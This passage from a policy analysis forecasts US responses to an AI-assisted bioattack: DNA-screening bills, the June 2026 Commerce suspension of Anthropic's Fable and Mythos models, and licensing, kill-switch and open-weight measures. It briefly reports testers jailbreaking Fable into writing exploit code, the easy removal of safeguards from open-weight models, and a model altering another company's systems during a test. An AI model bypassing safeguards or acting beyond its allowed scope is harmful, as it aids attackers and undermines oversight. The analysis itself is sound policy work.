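| Suspicious orders | Reports to the FBI and other authorities | A shared system for spotting one customer's order split among several suppliers |
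| Benchtop machines | New machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline use | Makers and resellers must screen sequences and customers |
| Who enforces | Funding agencies, with NIST testing suppliers | The Commerce Department audits; the attorney general sues |
| Penalties | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility | Court orders; damages up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a firm |
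| Revision | Review at least every four years; a president can change it at any time | Review at least every two years; only Congress can repeal it |

The bill would bind many more suppliers than the White House policy but specifies fewer duties. Commerce would keep the list of dangerous sequences and could quickly add new ones provisionally. Auditors would test suppliers at random with fake attempts to buy something dangerous, and a supplier that failed would get a grace period before losing its approved status. Large suppliers could probably afford damages of $750,000, so losing approval may deter them more. Anyone with federal money would then have to stop buying from them.

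Several clauses are meant to limit the burden. Universities with a good record could get faster reviews, suppliers could skip the customer check for clearly harmless products, and Commerce would help suppliers judge ambiguous cases. However, the bill authorises no new money for any of this. Surprisingly, it also lacks an explicit record-keeping duty, though Commerce might add one through the audit rules. The enforcement clause needs correcting because it refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist.

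A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). It appears to be the bill that ChinaTalk attributes to August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, and describes as narrower than the Senate bill. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and also cover American suppliers' sales to foreign customers, which the Senate bill omits.

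A milder bill, H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, has got further than either. It would have NIST develop voluntary standards, with $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* promotes it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". The Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* shows that the House took it up under a fast procedure for uncontroversial bills, and BillTrack50 reports that it reached the Senate on 21 July. A 2024 version lapsed when that Congress ended, and AGORA's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2024) lists it as defunct.

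The mandatory bills are also close to lapsing. Neither had become law by mid-November 2026, and any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. NTI was already aiming for enactment early in the next Congress.

### The June 2026 letter and the objections

On 3 June 2026, many scientists, technologists and former officials published an open letter asking Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and for the equipment that makes it. They also wanted suppliers to keep records, and they urged Congress to act that session. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, the Nobel laureate chemist David Baker and the cryptographer Martin Hellman, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Leaders of American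 companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter.

The DNA makers have a commercial reason to support the bill. A supplier that screens pays for staff, delays some orders and turns some away, and Gammack complains that a rival that doesn't screen may win the business. The Office of Senator Cotton lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks as endorsing the bill. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) says many leading firms already meet the bill's standards, so for them a mandate would mostly add to competitors' costs.

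This invites the objection that established firms would write the rules to suit themselves. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture among the main policy challenges, along with gridlock in Congress. The worry is reasonable, but the law is meant to make careless suppliers pay for screening. Capture would do more harm in the detailed rules, for instance if Commerce adopted a testing standard that only one vendor's software could meet, and Aclid, another endorser, sells screening software.

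Another objection is that the effort goes to the wrong place. Gronvall calls screening necessary but only one tool among many, because people can alter DNA without ordering any, and she would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on screening, welcomed the new policy in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026), but wrote that recent technical advances mean screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. The charity is prepared to give screening a lower priority if screening becomes less robust. It also reported that, as far as it could tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

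These objections are about how much good a law would do. They don't help much in predicting whether Congress would pass one, because a legislator can believe all of them and still vote yes.

### Why this is the likeliest statute

A bill written in advance saves time because it already defines a supplier, names the department in charge and sets the fines, each of which can take a committee months to settle. Firms and agencies have had a chance to complain, so leaders have less reason to fear surprises after the vote. Sponsors in both parties can vouch for the bill to colleagues who have never thought about the subject. Japan could ban chemical weapons so soon after the Tokyo attack because it also had a finished text.

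The Cotton–Klobuchar bill also has the advantage of being short. It leaves the hardest technical question, which sequences are dangerous, to the commerce secretary, so Congress could pass it without settling that question. NIST is due to write standards and test software under the White House policy even without the bill. If an attack came after NIST finished, Commerce could use much of that work.

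The bill would closely fit an attack that used ordered DNA. As in 2002, legislators would need an explanation of what went wrong more than they would need a culprit. The DNA order would give them a simple explanation, which is that a company made the material and shipped it without asking enough questions. Blaming an AI model would require a longer argument about what the attacker could have done without it.

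Few people would lobby hard against the bill. The largest suppliers want it, and a supplier that didn't screen would find it hard to object in public. The Trump administration has shown some sympathy. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, in the Washington Examiner, points out that the administration's AI Action Plan calls screening a critical safeguard. AI developers have also backed the bill. Their support may be sincere, but it also serves their interests because, as ChinaTalk notes, the burden falls mainly on synthesis companies rather than AI developers. After an attack involving a chatbot, its developer would have a strong incentive to present DNA screening as the proper remedy.

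Despite this support, neither mandatory bill had passed six months after the letter, and the bill that had cleared one chamber was the voluntary one. The delay looks more like a lack of attention than a lack of votes. Screening has few opponents, and an attack would create the deadline it has lacked, forcing congressional leaders to give it floor time.

### What could still delay it

Timing could matter a great deal. If the attack came in early 2027, sponsors might not yet have reintroduced their bills, new members would be learning their committees' work, and the House and Senate versions would still differ. Leaders could get around these obstacles by attaching the text to a spending or defence bill, as Congress did in December 2022 with its bar on some foreign research funding. A standalone bill would need Senate floor time, because one objection can block passage by unanimous consent,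 which the kill-switch bill's sponsor tried.

The White House policy might also reduce the pressure for legislation. Within days of an attack, officials could order its dates brought forward. That order would be binding and probably the first legal step on screening. They could move the dates only so far, because NIST has to approve screening software before anyone can be required to use it. Even so, a president could announce that the government had acted, and some legislators would prefer to see how the policy worked before adding to it. The voluntary standards bill offers another way to relieve the pressure.

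Members of Congress who want AI licensing, limits on open-weight models or liability for developers would try to add their proposals to a popular, fast-moving screening bill. If they succeeded, opponents of those proposals would oppose the screening bill too. Its sponsors would probably resist the additions, and in the contained case they would probably win, since leaders would want something to pass soon.

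States could act before Congress. Gammack mentions a California bill, AB 1864, that would impose similar duties within the state, and argues that rules that differ between states would be hard to administer and easy to evade. A state law passed after an attack would therefore make suppliers want a federal law even more.

Penalties would come long after the law passed. Commerce would have a year to write its rules and might take longer, since the White House missed its own 90-day deadline for a new screening policy by 15 months. Suppliers that failed an audit would then get a grace period. If the statute took eight months to pass, as the Bioterrorism Act did, inspectors might not penalise anyone until well into the third year after the attack. The White House policy takes full effect in October 2027 with or without an attack, so forecasters should not attribute the first loss of a university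 grant under it to an attack.

### If the attacker never ordered DNA

The argument from fit fails if the attacker used no synthetic DNA, which is quite likely in the contained case. The agent in that case does not spread between people, and in the past people who wanted such agents did not need to order DNA. Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria by post, and prosecutors traced the anthrax letters to an army laboratory. A new attacker might likewise steal or smuggle a sample, or work in a laboratory that already had one.

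Legislators would then look first at whoever had held the pathogen. They could tighten the 2002 registration rules or write into law the government-wide research policy of 20 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, that policy bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Like the screening policy, it relies mainly on the threat of losing grants. Legislators would also look at border checks. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, customs officers can seize suspect biological material but lack standard procedures for identifying it, and local authorities have found unlicensed laboratories only by accident.

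Fewer people have bills ready on contract laboratories, live pathogens and other physical materials, and Sentinel Bio is only now starting a programme on them. The screening bill might therefore pass even if it matched the attack poorly, because it would be the closest available bill with "biosecurity" in its title. The 1996 pathogen controls were also a poor match for the Tokyo attack.

The estimates below are judgements that start from the base rates for earlier shocks (25% within a year, 50% within three) and are adjusted upward for the scale of the attack, the legislative text already available and the industry's support. "Law" means a federal statute that requires commercial suppliers in general to screen orders from any buyer. Voluntary standards and rules that apply only to grant recipients do not count.

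| Condition | Law within one year | Law within three years |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 15% | 40% |
| Contained case, attacker ordered synthetic DNA | 65% | 85% |
| Contained case, attacker did not | 35% | 60% |

If one contained attack in three involved ordered DNA, which is a guess, the combined figures would be about 45% within a year and 68% within three. The biggest uncertainty is the baseline. Someone who expects the next Congress to pass the bill even without an attack would raise every figure in the table and expect an attack to make less difference.

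The response would also depend on the supplier. If the attacker bought from a company that screened properly and missed the danger, a screening mandate would look like a weak answer, and Congress might fund better screening software first. If the supplier was foreign, the Cotton–Klobuchar bill would still apply, because it covers anyone selling to people in the United States, but the attorney general would struggle to collect damages from a firm with no American assets. Legislators would probably add import controls, which would take longer to negotiate.

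In the pandemic case, a contagious, visibly engineered virus would lead people to suspect that synthetic DNA was used, even if investigators couldn't identify an order. Scientists might agree that the virus was engineered long before governments agreed on who did it, and that could be enough to persuade legislators to require screening. But legislators would be busy with the disease for most of the first year, so the one-year figure should be close to the 35% in the bottom row, while the three-year figure could reach 75%.

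## Suspending and licensing AI models in the United States

A DNA-screening law would not restrict the AI model itself. In the contained case, with thousands dead and investigators holding the attacker's chat logs, many people would want the model switched off. The US government did something similar in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order took two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days, although nobody had died. This is the clearest example of how fast officials can act against a closed model, but it is a single case, and hostility between the company and the administration makes it unusual.

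### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI security that invited developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The arrangement was voluntary, and MeriTalk notes that the order expressly gave agencies no authority to require licences or permits for new models.

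A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On the same day a tester at Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had found a way past Fable's safeguards within hours of getting access, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, found another. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government's concern was therefore hacking, and biology played no part in either side's account, although Mythos 5 also lacked Fable's strict biological safeguards, according to Center for AI Safety's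 *AISN #75*.

Officials and Anthropic argued for about a day. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials the problem was limited and specific, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. A company source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic did not do so, and the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m., three days after the release.

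The letter barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

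Both sides accept that the government asked for a withdrawal and Anthropic declined, but they disagree about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the administration then acted reluctantly, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). He said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called it a narrow loophole that exposed minor, already known vulnerabilities, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases. Anthropic, which had a stake in the result, later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit. It also reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre judged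 its safeguards extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June he let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. It had promised Lutnick that it would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these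 promises.

In the same weeks, the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed without an order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

### The legal device

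Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. Export rules normally apply to listed goods and technologies, but the Commerce Department can also write privately to one company to say that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The government could act in an afternoon because the requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that such a letter also doesn't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary licence decision gets, according to S&P Global (2026).

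The department had used these letters mainly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Applying one to a running AI model was new, and the legal basis was weak in places. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items at risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which does little to explain why the order also covered Canadians.

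A more basic question is whether a foreigner who uses a chatbot receives an export, since the user gets the model's answers but not the model. Mayer Brown notes that the department said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The firm also notes that a bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the rules on exports to foreigners inside the United States don't cover compiled programs, even though an engineer could laboriously reconstruct the source code from them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*,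 considers the department's authority plausible and suggests that the government might treat dangerous answers, rather than access, as the controlled technology.

No court settled the point. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, while the case was still pending. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress from both parties had also demanded the legal basis and the evidence, and asked what would get the models restored, with a deadline of day 14 for an answer. A government can therefore rely on a doubtful power for a suspension of only a few weeks, because judges and legislators take longer than that to act.

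A biological attack would give the Commerce Department better grounds for restricting a model through an is-informed letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), these letters ordinarily concern activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, and after an attack officials could point to an actual case. But the power would still concern exports, so an order restricting foreigners' access would not apply to Americans working in the United States, even if one of them had carried out the attack. The order would shut down a model for everyone only if the developer again couldn't distinguish its foreign customers from its American ones, and developers have had good reason since June to learn to do this.

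### The first month after an attack through a closed model

The June timetable suggests that the process of issuing an order would cause little delay. Most of the 30 days would go on establishing that a model had been involved and identifying it. In the contained case, that might take two or three weeks, and an order could follow within a day.

A suspension order might not be needed. Anthropic held out over a flaw it considered trivial, but a developer facing thousands of deaths would probably act before being ordered to. Its lawyers, insurers and large customers would all be pressing it to do so. It could take the whole model down, or block biology questions and keep serving programmers and accountants. Fable already routes most biology research tasks to a weaker model, so a developer could extend that kind of block within hours. Officials might accept the narrower block, since a better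 filter ended the June dispute.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 also suggests that a company on reasonable terms with the administration may get a request where Anthropic got a letter. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein relays reports that the government had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. Officials would therefore probably use formal orders against other developers less often than this episode suggests. They would also go further after a catastrophic attack, because nobody had died when they issued the June order.

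Anthropic's argument that its competitors' models could do the same thing was a reason to lift the restriction in June, but after an attack it would be a reason to extend the restriction to every comparable model, including some that hospitals, banks and federal agencies use all day. Tom Tugendhat, a British MP, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies lost access overnight when Anthropic shut off just two models. A general suspension might be tolerable for a couple of days, as the grounding of civil aviation was in 2001, but hardly for 18 days.

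Restoration would probably also follow the June order, with vetted institutions regaining access before the public. The public might wait far longer for biology. Such an interim arrangement could easily become permanent managed access without anybody voting for it.

### Licensing and its alternatives

Licensing is the only proposal under which a model stays unreleased until an official approves it. Under the others, a developer can release a model, or keep it available, unless someone intervenes.

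A working licensing system would need a law defining which models it covers, usually by the cost of training or the developer's revenue. The developer would apply for a licence and hand over the model and its test results. An agency would run its own tests, then approve the release, refuse it or attach conditions, such as strong filters on biology. The agency would also need the power to withdraw the licence later and to punish anyone who releases a covered model without one.

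| Instrument | When it acts | What the government can do | Example from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Before release | Refuse, set conditions, revoke | Sanders–Casar bill; Jayapal's charters |
| Mandatory testing | Before release, for a fixed period | Require fixes, but must let the model go if it misses the deadline | Gottheimer–Lawler bill |
| Emergency suspension | During use | Stop a model that poses an imminent danger | FRONTIER Act; AI Kill Switch Act; Anthropic's draft |
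| Independent audits | At intervals | Act on what the auditors report | FRONTIER Act; Anthropic's draft |
| Incident reporting | After something goes wrong | Investigate and warn others | FRONTIER Act; AI Kill Switch Act; Anthropic's draft |
| Liability | After harm | Leave victims to sue | Hawley–Murphy bill |

Only two of these proposals are clearly licensing schemes. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers would need its authorisation to build or distribute the most advanced models, and some violators could face 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan is closer to bank regulation. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from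 Congress, renewable every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that she has not introduced the plan as a bill and that it doesn't define "AI company".

The bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November comes close to licensing. Developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before release, and the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. MeriTalk reports that a developer could go ahead if the government failed to finish in time. An agency too short of staff to meet the deadline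 would therefore be unable to block releases.

Emergency powers appear in more drafts than any other measure, but their strength varies widely. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary stop a company from using a model internally as well as from selling it, according to Crowell & Moring. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine a developer up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, Broadband Breakfast reports. Anthropic's draft is the narrowest. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's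 control. Every other agency would lose any power to suspend a model.

Anthropic's draft would therefore have ruled out the June order, which was presumably one of the draft's aims. It would also be hard to apply in the contained case. Once the attackers were in custody, Commerce would have to show that the model posed a threat of helping someone else soon. After thousands of deaths, a judge would probably agree, but the developer could reply that it had already fixed the flaw.

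Size thresholds create another gap. Lieu's kill-switch bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, and Anthropic's framework also covers only the largest developers. A biological design tool from a university laboratory would fall far below both thresholds.

Liability is the only policy tool that needs no regulator, but the current bills cover a different harm. The Hawley–Murphy bill would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue, but not people poisoned by someone who had taken advice from a chatbot. The families of those poisoned would have to rely on ordinary negligence law and on the developer's published statements about what its model could do. AI companies would ask Congress for the kind of liability protection it gave airlines after 11 September.

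### Where the president, the companies and the states stand

Trump opposes general AI rules. On 29 September 2026, the Associated Press reported, he vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board safety committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court could enforce it. After an attack, the administration could cite it as a reason to delay regulation, or Congress could turn its terms into law, since the companies would struggle to oppose commitments they had already made.

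His officials have been much less hands-off with individual companies. When Lutnick lifted the June controls, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Kessler told the House that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security, but at the same hearing he said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process. A voluntary review backed by that threat is a kind of licensing, without published standards or a right of appeal. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy was being made through private letters.

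Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for legislation. After the June episode, Anthropic said the rules should be "codified in strong regulation and applied equally". Days before the episode, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous. OpenAI said in June that the government's access process shouldn't become the long-term default, and Reuters reported that on 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules. A statute would serve both companies' interests by protecting them from sudden letters, and a national one might also spare them a different rulebook in every state.

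Critics of regulating AI out of fear of biological weapons make two main arguments. The first is that the models add little to what a determined person can already find, and they can cite the 2025 laboratory trial with novices to support it. The second is that rules would hold back American developers while Chinese developers carried on. An attack would badly weaken the first argument, though defence lawyers would still say the attacker could have managed with a search engine. The second argument would be largely unaffected, and opponents of licensing would rely on it.

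Congress has changed more than the White House has. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the incoming House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto would take 11 more senators and roughly 30 more representatives than they have. Some incoming committee leaders were also lobbying in November against a special panel on AI, to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

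The dispute most likely to delay a bill is over state law. Companies want a federal statute to replace state rules, while most Democrats want states to remain free to go further. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have stopped states from adding certain duties. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, proposed in November to override only weaker state laws. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, says he would reject any federal bill that set a ceiling on state rules. In the Senate, negotiators' September draft combined an override of state laws with a legal duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the grief and anger after an attack, lawmakers might set this dispute aside for a few weeks, but it would return when they began drafting.

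The state laws require much less than licensing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. After an attack, these states could strengthen their laws, and the elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments. California could plausibly pass a testing requirement before Congress did.

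### Forecasts for the two reference cases

The estimates for the first 30 days of the contained case use a guess of 70% for the chance that the AI link becomes public in that time. If the link becomes public, the model has perhaps an 80% chance of going offline for all American users, with or without an order. The chance of a binding federal order restricting access, even if only for foreigners, would be about 45%, and the chance of an order cutting off all Americans would be about 15%. The figures below are these chances multiplied by 70% and rounded.

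| Within 30 days | No attack | Contained case | Pandemic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's model goes offline for all American users, for any reason | – | 55% | Under 1% |
| A federal order restricts access to some closed model | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| A federal order cuts off all American users of some closed model | Under 1% | 10% | 1% |

The 5% estimate for no attack accounts for the one such order issued in the first eleven months of 2026, which is given less weight because of the Pentagon quarrel. The estimate for the pandemic case is barely different, because nobody can switch off a published Chinese model and nobody would have established for months that AI was involved. The estimate would be much the same for a contained case with an open-weight model. If Congress had passed something like the FRONTIER Act beforehand, the 10% estimate for a full suspension would rise to perhaps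 30%, since officials would have clear power over domestic users.

The forecast for new laws is separate, but it also starts from the base rates after earlier shocks. The scale of the attack and the number of finished draft bills raise these estimates, while the president's opposition, the dispute over state law and the companies' political spending lower them.

| Federal statute enacted | No attack (1 year / 3 years) | Contained case | Pandemic case |
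|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency power to suspend a model | 10% / 30% | 35% / 60% | 12% / 45% |
| Mandatory government or independent testing before release | 8% / 25% | 25% / 50% | 10% / 40% |
| Licensing | Under 1% / 3% | 3% / 12% | 1% / 10% |

An emergency power to suspend AI models is the most likely measure because members of both parties and Anthropic have already proposed one in writing, and because it addresses the obvious complaint that the government could not shut the model down. A testing requirement is somewhat less likely. It needs technical standards, and people would have less confidence in testing if the model had passed its tests before the attack. In the pandemic scenario, an American testing law would not affect the Chinese model responsible. Legislators would probably still pass one in some cases, since American companies are the ones they can regulate.

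### What it would take for licensing to pass

A licensing law would need a president willing to sign it. Trump might do so if he changed his mind, and he did approve of switching off Fable, but his successor, who takes office in January 2029, is more likely to. The three-year window after an attack in 2027 would include roughly a year of the new administration. If the attack came in early 2029, the new administration would have its whole term ahead of it and no record of opposing AI rules.

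The government would also need a way to tell dangerous models from safe ones, because a regulator that refused a licence using thresholds as loose as the developers' own would probably lose in court. An agency could spend two or three years building tests that a judge would accept. A mandatory testing law might therefore be the usual route to licensing, because it would create the staff, the standards and a list of models that had performed badly on the tests.

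Most importantly, milder measures would have to fail publicly. Congress closed the gap in its 1996 pathogen rules only after the anthrax letters. A second AI-assisted attack, using a model that had passed a federal review or that a court had declined to suspend, would strengthen the case for licensing far more than any first attack could.

The executive branch could impose a partial licensing system without Congress. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that the Commerce Department could put AI models above some technical threshold into a holding category of its export list, which would replace private letters with a published rule for all developers. Developers would then need licences to serve foreign customers, and any company that couldn't separate foreign users from the rest would in effect need a licence to release a model at all. In the contained case, the chance of such a rule within a year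 is about 20%, several times the chance of a licensing statute.

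## Open-weight models, cloud services and computing power

A letter like the one that took Fable and Mythos offline in June 2026 would have no effect on a model whose parameters are already public. After an attack that involved such a model, officials would have to act against future publishers, hosting sites, cloud companies, chip sellers and users. The legal basis for much of this would be weak, and several of the measures would not stop the kind of attacker who prompted them, though governments might adopt some of them anyway.

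### Why nobody can recall a published model

The parameters of an open-weight model are a very large file, and each copy works without further contact with the developer. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that such models come with "no undo button". Developers attach licences that forbid misuse but can rarely enforce them. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

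Too many copies of open-weight models exist for a government to recall them. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, and about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face build on Qwen. A derivative is a modified copy under a new name, so a government that banned one model would also have to decide how much modification makes it a different model.

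The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) points out that questions to a copy on somebody's own machine leave no record with any company. Safeguards built into the file might have made up for this, but nobody has found a way to stop users from removing them. Guerra's team at RAND found that removing them was trivial and that the open-weight models it tested in 2026 were quite comparable in capability to the leading closed ones. She says it is unclear whether researchers will ever build tamper-resistant safeguards. Her team tested what the models could do, not whether anybody could carry out an attack with them, which she says is really hard to test.

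Other measurements support Casper's estimate of a lag of about six months. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, but compared only cyber capabilities. The Commerce Department's testing centre judged in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese firm Z.ai, was comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released about six months earlier.

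### Five measures and their legal footing

A government could ban future publication of models above some capability level, require tests before release, order hosting sites to remove model files, bar firms from offering a model, or punish people for possessing one.

| Measure | Federal power today | Free-speech objection | Whom it would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing models above a capability threshold | No statute; export rules exempt published material | Strongest, because it stops publication in advance | American developers |
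| Tests before release | A voluntary review | Moderate, if the tests are quick | Developers who want American customers |
| Removal from hosting sites | No general takedown power | Strong | People who download from American sites |
| Ban on firms offering the model | Considerable for Chinese models, little for American ones | Weaker, because it concerns commerce | Cloud companies and other businesses |
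| Punishment for possession | None for the file itself | Strong | Researchers and firms, and attackers the police have already caught |

A ban on publishing model parameters would face a court challenge first. The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether parameters are speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Parameters are a harder case because nobody can read them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. Government lawyers defending a ban after an attack would surely cite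 *Corley*.

Vagle argues that any system for licensing model parameters should include First Amendment protections, whether or not parameters count as speech. The history of encryption suggests he is right. In the 1990s the United States required a licence to publish strong encryption software online, and Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued. In 1999 a panel of appeals judges found the scheme unconstitutional, mainly because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and lacked proper court review. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case with more judges, but the government then relaxed the rules and the question was never settled. A ban with a measurable threshold, a short deadline and quick access to a judge would be more likely to survive in court, but Congress would be unlikely to draft one that carefully in the first month.

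The other difficulty is the threshold, because somebody has to measure whether a model crosses it. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their proposed standards, and most met none. They argue that existing evaluation practice was largely designed for closed models. A useful test of an open model has to include the version with its safeguards removed, since an attacker would use that version.

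The government's existing tests apparently exclude open models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign led by the chipmaker Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. He thinks the exclusion makes little sense. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a badly configured security test, and Meta planned to publish the parameters of its successor. He thinks any reason for testing Muse Spark 1.1 would also apply to the successor.

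The usual objection to testing open-weight models is that it is pointless if users can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models. This is true but not very persuasive, because the developer of a closed model can repair it or cut the user off. His argument is stronger if the tests measure the model's underlying capability, and he accepts that mandatory reviews would therefore need a ban on models that fail.

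Such a ban would depend on the sites that host the models. Copyright law lets an owner demand the removal of a file, but officials have no equivalent power over dangerous models, so they would probably begin by asking sites to remove them. Hugging Face, an American company, would presumably agree within hours if thousands of people had died. If officials threatened a site that refused, they would risk a claim under *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private firms in order to suppress views the government dislikes.

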